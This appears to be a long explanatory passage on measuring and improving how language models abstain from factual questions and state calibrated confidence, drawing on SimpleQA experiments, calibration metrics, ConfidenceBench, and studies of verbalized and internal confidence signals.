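| Model | Unstated, penalty 0 | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, penalty 0 | Stated, penalty 1 |
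|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

(The instructions for rerunning the experiment, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5, so it isn't certain which of the two produced the GPT-5 row.)

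The check lowers every score in the first column, which gives developers the reason described earlier to leave it out. When the prompt states the scoring, the check raises every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9.

The more useful comparison for a user is between the figures without the check in the two columns with a penalty of 1. The questions and scoring are the same in both columns, which differ only in whether the prompt mentions the scoring. Mentioning it raised Grok 4's score by 0.20, GPT-5's by 0.13, Claude's by 0.07 and Gemini's by 0.03. GPT-5's surplus of right answers over wrong ones therefore grew from about 50 to about 180 per 1,000 questions.

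For Grok 4 and Claude, adding a sentence that states the penalty helped about as much as the consistency check, which requires getting two answers and comparing them. For the other two models, the check helped more. All four models scored highest with both, so the check can still help someone who already states the penalty.

### What GPT-5-mini's abstentions were worth

Kalai and colleagues also gave the same questions to two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, once on their own and once with the instruction to guess.

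| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

(These shares differ somewhat from the ones OpenAI published for the same pair, probably because the settings differed.)

When asked only the question, the older model, o4-mini, gets 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini gets 16.0%. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often.

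The instruction to guess made GPT-5-mini attempt another 61.7% of the questions, or about 2,670 of them. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9. So only about 9% of the extra attempts were right (5.8/61.7), compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction (16.0/36.8). The 9% is a net figure, because the model may also have changed some of its original answers.

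GPT-5-mini's extra attempts were right about a fifth as often as its others, so its abstentions were a good sign that it was unlikely to answer correctly. If it had declined questions at random, the two rates would have been about the same. Claude Opus 4.5 shows a weaker version of the same pattern. It abstained on 33% of the questions when the scoring was unstated, and the instruction to guess raised its share of right answers by only nine percentage points.

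Asked 100 questions of this difficulty without further instructions, GPT-5-mini would give about 16 right answers and 21 wrong ones, and decline the other 63. Adding "make your best guess" would produce about 22 right answers and 77 wrong ones, with almost nothing to tell them apart. Guessing on the declined questions is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about a tenth as much harm as a right one does good (5.8 more right answers against 55.9 more wrong ones). This is seldom the case when someone intends to use the answer, though it may be in a pub quiz.

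GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the bare questions, which was still not cautious enough for many purposes. It answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, so at a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer it scores −4.8 points per 100 questions, slightly worse than a model that always abstains.

### When the prompt doesn't mention a penalty

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests that leave it out are closer to everyday use. Without one, the model relies on whatever balance between answering and abstaining its training produced. They note that OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how far apart these outcomes are.

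On questions like SimpleQA's, GPT-5-mini's default replies break even at a penalty of about 0.77 (16.0/20.8) per wrong answer. A user who would lose more than that from an error has a reason to tell the model so.

A model could also infer the stakes from the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and a good assistant should need more certainty before giving the second. They suggest that tests with unstated scoring could measure this ability, although assessing different harms is difficult. Their experiment used only numerical thresholds, so it can't show how well a description such as "I'm about to have this engraved" works, though most people would more naturally write that.

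### Why high thresholds are only roughly obeyed

In all but one case, the four large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. They still didn't abstain enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces their scores at the higher penalties when the prompt stated the scoring and no consistency check was used.

| Model | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
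|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

All eight results are below zero, the score a model would have got by replying "I don't know" to every question. At a penalty of 9, a model breaks even only if 90% of its answers are right. Gemini's score of −1.50 means that at most 75% of its answers were right. A model that answers every question and gets 75% right scores 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.50, and one that answers fewer questions must get a smaller share of them right to score that low. By the same calculation, none of the four models can have got more than about 80% of its answers right.

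Two faults could produce these scores. A model might apply the threshold correctly but overestimate its own accuracy, answering because it is "95% sure" when such answers are right only 75% of the time. Or it might have a reasonable estimate but fail to compare it with the threshold. Kalai and colleagues interpret the scores as overconfidence, but the scores alone don't rule out the second fault.

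Moon tested small open-weight models for the second fault by supplying the estimate. The prompt gave the model a question, its own earlier answer and a stated probability that the answer was right, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model following the rule would switch from abstaining to answering at the stated threshold. The final version of OLMo 3 7B switched at about 55% when the threshold was 50%, at 64% when it was 75%, and at 68% when it was 90%. Its switching point rose with the threshold, as it should, but by 13 points instead of 40. Most of the other small models in the main test responded even less to the threshold.

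A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, responded more to the instructed threshold, abstaining more often as it rose, but gave too little weight to its own confidence. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a one-point increase in the model's confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold. If the user raised the threshold by 10 points, the model's confidence would have to rise by about 15 points for it to remain equally likely to answer.

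A stated threshold is therefore better treated as a request for more or less caution than as a guarantee. Someone who needs 75% of answers to be right should probably ask for more than that. On questions as hard as SimpleQA's, even when the prompt asked for 90%, at most 80% of answers were right.

### Too many abstentions

A prompt can also make a model decline questions it would have answered correctly. Moon compared several prompt additions on the same 500 factual questions, using 12 versions of four small open-weight models (3 to 8 billion parameters).

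| Added to the question | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| 75% threshold, after a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| 75% threshold | 20% |
| The same threshold, written as a 3-point penalty | 24% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| 75% threshold, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

The wording of the instruction had a much larger effect than the number in it. With the last line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without that line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise it. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of the questions.

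When the models had to answer all 500 questions, they got about 235 right on average. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 91% of the questions, answering about 45 and getting about 38 right. These answers were fairly reliable, but the user got nearly 200 fewer correct answers.

How much that matters depends on the stakes. Moon also tried having a separate program decide whether to release each answer. The program asked the model whether its answer was true, corrected the resulting probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. With a 50% threshold, it released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. The "I abstain" prompt produced answers to only 7% of the questions, which is far too cautious for a user who can tolerate some errors. With a 75% threshold, the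 program had no clear advantage.

Large models can also be too cautious. Moon cites a finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10%. But commercial chatbots did abstain more at higher thresholds in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, so the exact percentages from small models shouldn't be applied to them.

Users can reasonably start with a threshold and permission to say "I don't know", and add a strict choice between answering and abstaining only if the model still gives wrong answers. If the model declines nearly everything, including questions it should be able to answer, the user can remove the strict choice before lowering the threshold. It also helps to include a few questions with known answers, since abstaining on those shows that the prompt has made the model too cautious.

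### Training models to respect a threshold

Developers could make thresholds more dependable by training models on them. The obvious method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried this on Qwen3-14B. They trained the model at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85% to see whether it had learned the rule or only those three cases. At 85%, a right answer earned 0.15 points, a wrong one lost 0.85, and an abstention earned zero.

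Four variants of this training, each run three times, gave no consistent improvement. Each run used only 504 questions, so a company with a much larger budget might do better.

Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. They compared the selector with a simpler filter based on the original model's judgment of its answers. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the filter showed answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector showed answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Per 1,000 questions, the selector showed about 264 right answers and the filter about 156, with roughly 45 wrong answers each. On a second question set, NQ-Open, the selector beat the filter but still scored lower than never answering. Its estimates, which Terven and colleagues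 had adjusted on trivia questions, didn't transfer well enough to NQ-Open.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B directly on the decision to answer or abstain, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it had not been trained on, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. Another version, trained on four thresholds, did better, answering 64% at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. The same approach also worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher than it would have by always abstaining at a threshold it had not been trained on.

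Even the improved version of OLMo 3 answered far more questions when asked to be brief. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 75% rose from 5% to 93%. The same request had also lowered abstention in the untrained models. Anyone who states a penalty should therefore be careful about also asking for a short answer, and should say that "I don't know" is short enough.

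## Asking for likelihoods instead of one answer

If a prompt sets a threshold, the model has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and then decide whether that is likely enough. Moon's experiments showed that small models often get the decision wrong even when the prompt supplies the estimate. Users can make the decision themselves by asking for the probability instead. If the model gives 9 October 1950 a 70% chance, a user can accept the date to settle a bet but look it up before paying an engraver.

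Asking for likelihoods works only if answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. A user can get a probability from the model's token probabilities, from the agreement among repeated answers, or by asking the model to state one. The three numbers can differ widely for the same answer.

### Reading the token probabilities

Some APIs report the probability that the model computed for each token. On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token, so the probability of "B" is the model's confidence in option B. Getting this number requires no extra computation.

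Open questions are harder. "9 October 1950" takes several tokens, and "October 9, 1950" is a different sequence with the same meaning, so the probability of either sequence understates the model's confidence in the date. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gets around this with a second question. After the model has answered, the software adds "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." and reads the probabilities of the two replies:

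confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.63 and "No" has 0.27, the confidence is 0.63/0.90, or 70%. The model has to compute only one more token, so this also requires little processing.

A token probability measures how strongly the model favors one continuation, and how well it predicts whether an answer is correct depends on the model. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

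The probabilities from GPT-4o, a later model, needed a large correction on a four-option version of SimpleQA. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used 1,000 separate questions and found that the model's probabilities best matched its accuracy at a temperature of 4.1. At that temperature, a raw probability of 97%, with 1% on each of the other options, shrinks to about 50%. The options stay in the same order, so the model's answer doesn't change.

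### Counting agreement among repeated answers

The second method needs no special interface. The user can follow Nakkiran and colleagues in asking the same question several times and taking the share of the most common answer as the confidence. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and had another model group the ones that meant the same thing. Someone working by hand can open ten new chats. (They have to be new, because in a single chat the first answer becomes part of the context for the second.)

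Suppose the ten replies about X are "9 October 1950" four times, "October 9th, 1950" twice, "1950" once, and three dates in other years. The first six give the same date, so the confidence in the full date is 60%. If the user needs only the year, the reply "1950" counts too, and the confidence in the year is 70%. The right way to group the answers depends on what the user wants to know.

Sampling ten replies takes ten times as much compute as a single answer and still gives only a rough estimate. If the model would give a certain date 60% of the time in the long run, the date's share of ten samples will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and its share of 50 samples by about 7. At a temperature near zero, all ten replies will be nearly identical whatever the model's original probabilities were, so their agreement is very weak evidence of what those probabilities were.

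Agreement measures how similar the model's answers are to each other. A model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it in every chat, and the user will see 100% agreement on a false answer.

### Asking the model to state a probability

The easiest method in an ordinary chat window is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. A prompt for X's birthday could read: "When was X born? Give the most likely date and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is exactly right. 100 means certain, 50 means a coin flip, and a blind guess at the day would be below 1." The reference points help define the scale. The prompt says "exactly right" because a model could reasonably be 90% sure of the year but only 20% sure of the day.

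Asking a model to state its confidence takes a few extra tokens and works even when the developer hides the token probabilities. Researchers disagree about what the stated confidence measures. They can still test it against known answers, but they need a way to score a probability.

### The Brier score and calibration error

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but states 90% for every answer. Its right answers each score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and its wrong ones (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is

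0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33

If it states 60% instead, the average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. No other single number would score lower. For a model that states p and is right a share q of the time, the expected score is

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part depends only on how often the model is right, and the second is zero only when the stated probability equals that frequency. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, stating a probability that is too high or too low does not improve the model's expected score.

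Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch more directly. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 80 answers and gets 60 right, the gap is 15 percentage points. If it states 50% confidence in each of another 20 and gets 12 right, the gap is 10 points. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14. The result depends partly on where the tester sets the bin boundaries.

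A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. For example, a model that states 60% for everything and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for ranking answers, and 1 means every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

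### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They published the results in July and kept the 200 multiple-choice questions private so that developers couldn't train on them. Each model answered every question three times.

The table covers eight of the models and a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column, calculated from the accuracy, shows the Brier score each would have got by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

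| | Right | Brier score | Brier score with one flat number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
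| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with someone who guesses among the four options and honestly states 25% each time. That person scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models, the last five in the table, did worse.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because a guesser who is wrong three times in four is easy to predict. A model that is right about 60% of the time would score 0.24 even if it stated 60% confidence for every answer. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the guessing baseline, but their stated confidence still scored better than a constant number would have, so it carried some information. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same as a constant number. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, and a user would have been better off ignoring its percentages.

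The Brier score also improves when more answers are right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tie for the best score at 0.103, but Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Claude had the smaller calibration error (0.069 against 0.086). Their lead of 0.002 over the volunteer is well within the variation between runs.

The questions came in four types, with 50 of each:

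- High-precision mathematics, such as multiplying a particular decimal digit of one square root by another square root. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated here.
- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on these.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident here too, and some OpenAI and Google models refused to answer, mostly on copyright grounds.
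- Unknowable questions, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models tended to state 25% but were right considerably more often, so they were underconfident. (The wrong options may have been easier to rule out than the test's designers intended, though the volunteer got only 28% right.)

Word lookup is the type most like an obscure factual question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues identify the unknowable questions as the main source of miscalibration overall. This is somewhat reassuring, since a model that understates its chances mostly leads the user to do some unnecessary checking.

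Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 scored worse at low reasoning effort (0.141) than at standard or high effort. Newer models did not always score better, since Flash-Lite was one of Google's most recent models in the test. The scores are a poor guide to how well a current chatbot will do when asked for X's birthday, because newer flagship models have appeared since and an open-ended question has no list of options to weigh.

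### What post-training does to the numbers

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) traces the finding that post-training harms calibration to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. To find which step was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a small model, Mistral 7B, measuring confidence by how often sampled answers agreed. The base version and the version with only instruction tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had preference training was significantly worse. Their theory predicts this result because instruction tuning uses the same training objective as pretraining, which penalizes a model for putting the wrong probability on an answer, while preference training has no such penalty.

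Human preferences may make this worse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical response, meaning the one a base model was more likely to write, more helpful. Training on such ratings raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, just as a low temperature does. The theory covers answers of equal merit, so it presumably applies to facts mainly where the raters couldn't tell which answer was true.

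Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models were significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when a user supplied the same answer. A user could therefore ask about the date in a new chat: "One source gives 9 October 1950 as X's date of birth. How likely is that to be right?" This removes the extra confidence models have in their own answers, but naming a date can also push a model towards agreeing with it. It seems sensible to treat a large drop in confidence as a warning and to give little weight to confidence that stays high.

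Step-by-step reasoning can also make agreement among a model's answers understate or overstate the chance that the most common one is correct. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, a model is calibrated when it can predict, before writing anything, how its answers will be distributed. It can do that for the capital of France but not for a long calculation. On grade-school mathematics, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, even when it had only a modest lead. For example, if 60 of 100 attempts reach 42 and the other 40 give various other answers, the agreement is only 60%, though 42 is almost certainly correct. On harder competition problems, chat models that reasoned were overconfident.

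### Verbalized Sampling

Users can also ask a model for several answers at once, each with a stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, does this with prompts like "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". They designed it to restore the variety that preference training reduces. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name a US state 100 times, 95 of the answers were California and only two states appeared in all. With Verbalized Sampling, California came up five times and the answers covered 20 states. In creative writing, the method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

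For facts the gain is small. *Verbalized Sampling* includes a test on 300 SimpleQA questions, averaged over nine models.

| Prompt | Top answer right | Right answer among five |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Verbalized Sampling with reasoning | 34.8% | 48.5% |

Asking for probabilities as well added about two points without reasoning and about one with it. Even with the best prompt, the right answer was missing from all five responses more than half the time. The test didn't check whether the probabilities were accurate, so it gives no reason to believe that dates given a 30% probability are right 30% of the time.

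The improvement in variety seems to come mostly from asking for a list. On questions with at least 20 valid answers, direct prompts produced 10% of them on average, a plain request for a list produced 64%, and Verbalized Sampling produced 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) concluded that Verbalized Sampling did about the same as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. With GPT-4o and a limit of 100 answers, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 78% of the possible answers, while the best plain request covered 93%.

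Verbalized Sampling suits questions where the user wants a range of possibilities. When models were asked to roll a die many times, this method produced nearly even results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rolled mostly fours when asked directly. A model's training data includes the one-in-six chance of each face, but probably nothing comparable about X's birthday, so a list of five dates with percentages may be five guesses with made-up probabilities.

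### Is stated confidence just more text?

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that it is. When someone asks a language model how sure it is, the reply comes from the same next-token process as everything else. In their view, the model has learned how people talk about confidence, and that is different from learning how often it is right. They conclude that calibration has to come from outside the model and that making the model bigger won't supply it. (All three are affiliated with a company that is building the kind of system they recommend instead.)

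A model's stated confidence is generated text, but that alone doesn't make it uninformative. The answer "Darwin" is also generated text, and it is reliable because the computation that produces it depends on something the model learned about the book. Stated confidence is informative if the number also depends on something inside the model that is related to being right.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows that models contain a confidence signal and act on it. The researchers took 25 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model was given 500 other multiple-choice questions and could abstain. The model abstained on 66.5% of them when pushed towards low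 confidence and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

The signal influenced whether the model answered, but it wasn't a very good predictor of whether the answer was correct. As the model answered far more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. By those figures, the extra answers were right about 51% of the time, not much less often than its answers when it was most cautious.

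In the same study, the researchers also asked four models to state their confidence. Stated confidence correlated only weakly with the corrected token probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4) and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet each measure helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the other. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect some information that the token probabilities don't contain.

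Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced where the number comes from, again mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They found that the model forms an assessment as it finishes its answer, stores it at the line break that follows, and retrieves it when it has to write the rating. In one experiment, they took the activity at that line break from a question with a low rating and inserted it into one with a high rating. The question and answer stayed the same, but the stated confidence fell. The reverse swap raised it. If the number merely imitated how people talk, there would be little reason for it to follow a transplanted signal in this way. (Everyone on the team works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemma.)

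### When every answer gets a high number

Many models seldom state low confidence in their wrong answers, so their stated confidence does not faithfully reflect such a signal. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics questions from three small reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. Most of the stated values were near the top of the scale, even when the answer was wrong.

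Training the model with a reward based on the Brier score didn't fix this. It lowered the calibration error of Qwen3-8B, but the ranking score didn't improve, because the model's confidence mostly shifted between a few high values. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a short proof. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the replies it tries, and the adjustment to each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already states it. If the model says "95%" in 99 replies out of 100, it gets very little practice with other values, however much better they would score. Wang and colleagues therefore first train the model on examples from across the whole range of confidence values. The target for each example is the average of the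 model's success rate on the question and a score for that particular answer, which is 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. On a question the model gets right 70% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 85% and a wrong one 35%. This initial training improved both calibration and ranking under all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tests the dispute more directly by comparing a model's stated confidence with other signals in the same model. Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, though it got only 57% of them right.

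| Signal | Ranking score (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of the first token's probabilities | 0.701 |
| Best reading of the internal activity | 0.837 |
| Stated confidence after retraining | 0.774 |

The model's original stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the "just text" side would expect. But its internal activity separated them quite well, and after retraining on 2,000 questions, its stated confidence reflected much of that information. A control version, retrained on the same confidence targets in shuffled order, scored 0.501. Cacioli interprets the original failure as a readout problem, in which the information was present in the model but the stated confidence didn't convey it.

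(Cacioli also reports a score of 0.999 for ten repeated samples, which looks like a spectacular result for agreement. That score counts how many of the ten answers were *right*, which requires the answer key. A user can count only how many are the same.)

The retraining result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Cacioli's planned version left out questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, so almost every example taught the model to say 95%, and the ranking score fell to 0.509. The successful version, which wasn't planned in advance, put those questions back. It taught the model to use only two numbers, 95% and 5%. Answers marked 95% were right 77% of the time, and answers marked 5% were right 22% of the time. The model's accuracy on the trivia questions also dropped by 7.5 percentage points.

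These results favor the view that stated confidence reflects an internal signal, but they also explain why others find it so unreliable. Models habitually write "95%", and in some small models this habit hides nearly all of the signal. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range and was right more often when it gave higher numbers, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote either about 25% or something above 80%. A user can't tell from one reply which of these patterns a model follows.

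### Ranking answers before trusting the percentages

The safest use of these numbers is to decide what to check first. Suppose a user has 20 birthdays from the same model, 14 with a stated confidence of 95% and six between 60% and 85%. The six are the ones to look up first. This works even if the model is badly overconfident, provided its right answers tend to get higher numbers than its wrong ones. If all 20 say 95%, the ranking is useless, and the user can ask each question again in a few new chats and start with the answers that change. (Having the model weigh rival answers can also bring down inflated confidence.)

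Before treating "95%" as a probability, the user needs to test it by asking the same model similar questions with known answers, in the same wording, and counting how many of the "95%" answers are right. If 21 out of 30 are right, "95%" from this model means roughly 70%, though with so few answers the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. That whole range is below the 90% the engraver needs, which is enough to rule the model out as the only source.

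*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) made the same correction with more data, using 1,000 labeled examples to adjust GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on a task about how funny edited headlines are. The calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.329 to about 0.03. The Brier score only fell from 0.337 to 0.235, slightly better than the 0.25 from stating 50% for everything, so the corrected confidence still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

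The questions with known answers have to resemble the real ones. A model may be right 95% of the time when it gives 95% to a capital city but wrong most of the time when it gives 95% to an obscure birthday, so a test on capitals would make its birthday answers look much more reliable than they are. Terven and colleagues' trivia-based estimates failed on a second question set for much the same reason. For X, a better test would use other retired engineers whose birthdays the user can look up.

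## Offering options or asking the model to list them

If a model gives X's birth year as "1950, 40%", the user learns how it rated 1950 but not how it would have rated 1949 or 1951. The user can find out by including those alternatives in the prompt. Asking "Was X born in 1948, 1949, 1950 or 1951?" gives the model a choice, which is usually easier than producing the year unaided. Some of the improvement in its answers is real, but some comes from the list itself.

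The table gives invented probabilities for X, who was born in 1950. The last two columns include only the years on the list and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1.

| Year | No list | List with 1950 | List without 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1949 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1950 | 0.08 | 0.40 | – |
| 1951 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 1952 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 |
| All other years | 0.77 | – | – |

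The model has the same information about X in all three columns. A list that includes the right year raises that year's probability from 8% to 40% by ruling out the years that aren't listed. When the list omits the right year, the same effect raises the probability of 1949 from 5% to 33%, and every answer the model can give is false.

### Recognition and recall

A list can also help a model recall a fact it has stored but fails to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to just before the answer and had it finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions without the passage, and the model had to get all four right most of the time.

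By this test, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% with reasoning.

Two of the four questions reversed the direction of the source. If an article about the band Oasis mentions that their first gig was at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question is "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and for nine they were easier. Since the models could recognise the link from the club to the band, they must have stored it in some form, even when they failed to recall it in response to the open question.

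Zhong and colleagues saw the same gap when GPT-4o picked out teams of authors it couldn't name. A list therefore helps most with facts that are in the training text but hard to retrieve, and Wikipedia contains many of these. X's birthday probably isn't one of them, and a model that never stored the date can't recognise it.

### Four options on SimpleQA

The clearest measurement of how options affect accuracy is now rather old. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked six models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, first with no options and then with the right answer shuffled among three wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong options, which had to be plausible and of the same type as the right answer. With the options, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 73.4%.

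Random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so some of that rise is luck. Without options, GPT-4o failed to answer 64.9% of the questions correctly. Guessing on those would add 16.2 percentage points, for a total of 51.4%, but would not explain the remaining 22 points. The table shows the same correction for three other models.

| Model | No options | Four options | Expected with random choice | Points above that |
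|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 51.4% | 22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 40.3% | 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 31.3% | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 28.6% | 15 |

After correcting for random guessing, offering options helps the two larger models more than Llama, presumably because they have stored more facts to recognise. Chhikara concludes that smaller models benefit more, which is true of the raw scores. Llama's raw accuracy rises ninefold with options, but random guessing would produce most of that gain.

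(The correction assumes that the model keeps all its earlier right answers. It doesn't quite: options helped GPT-4o on 1,569 questions and hurt it on 137.)

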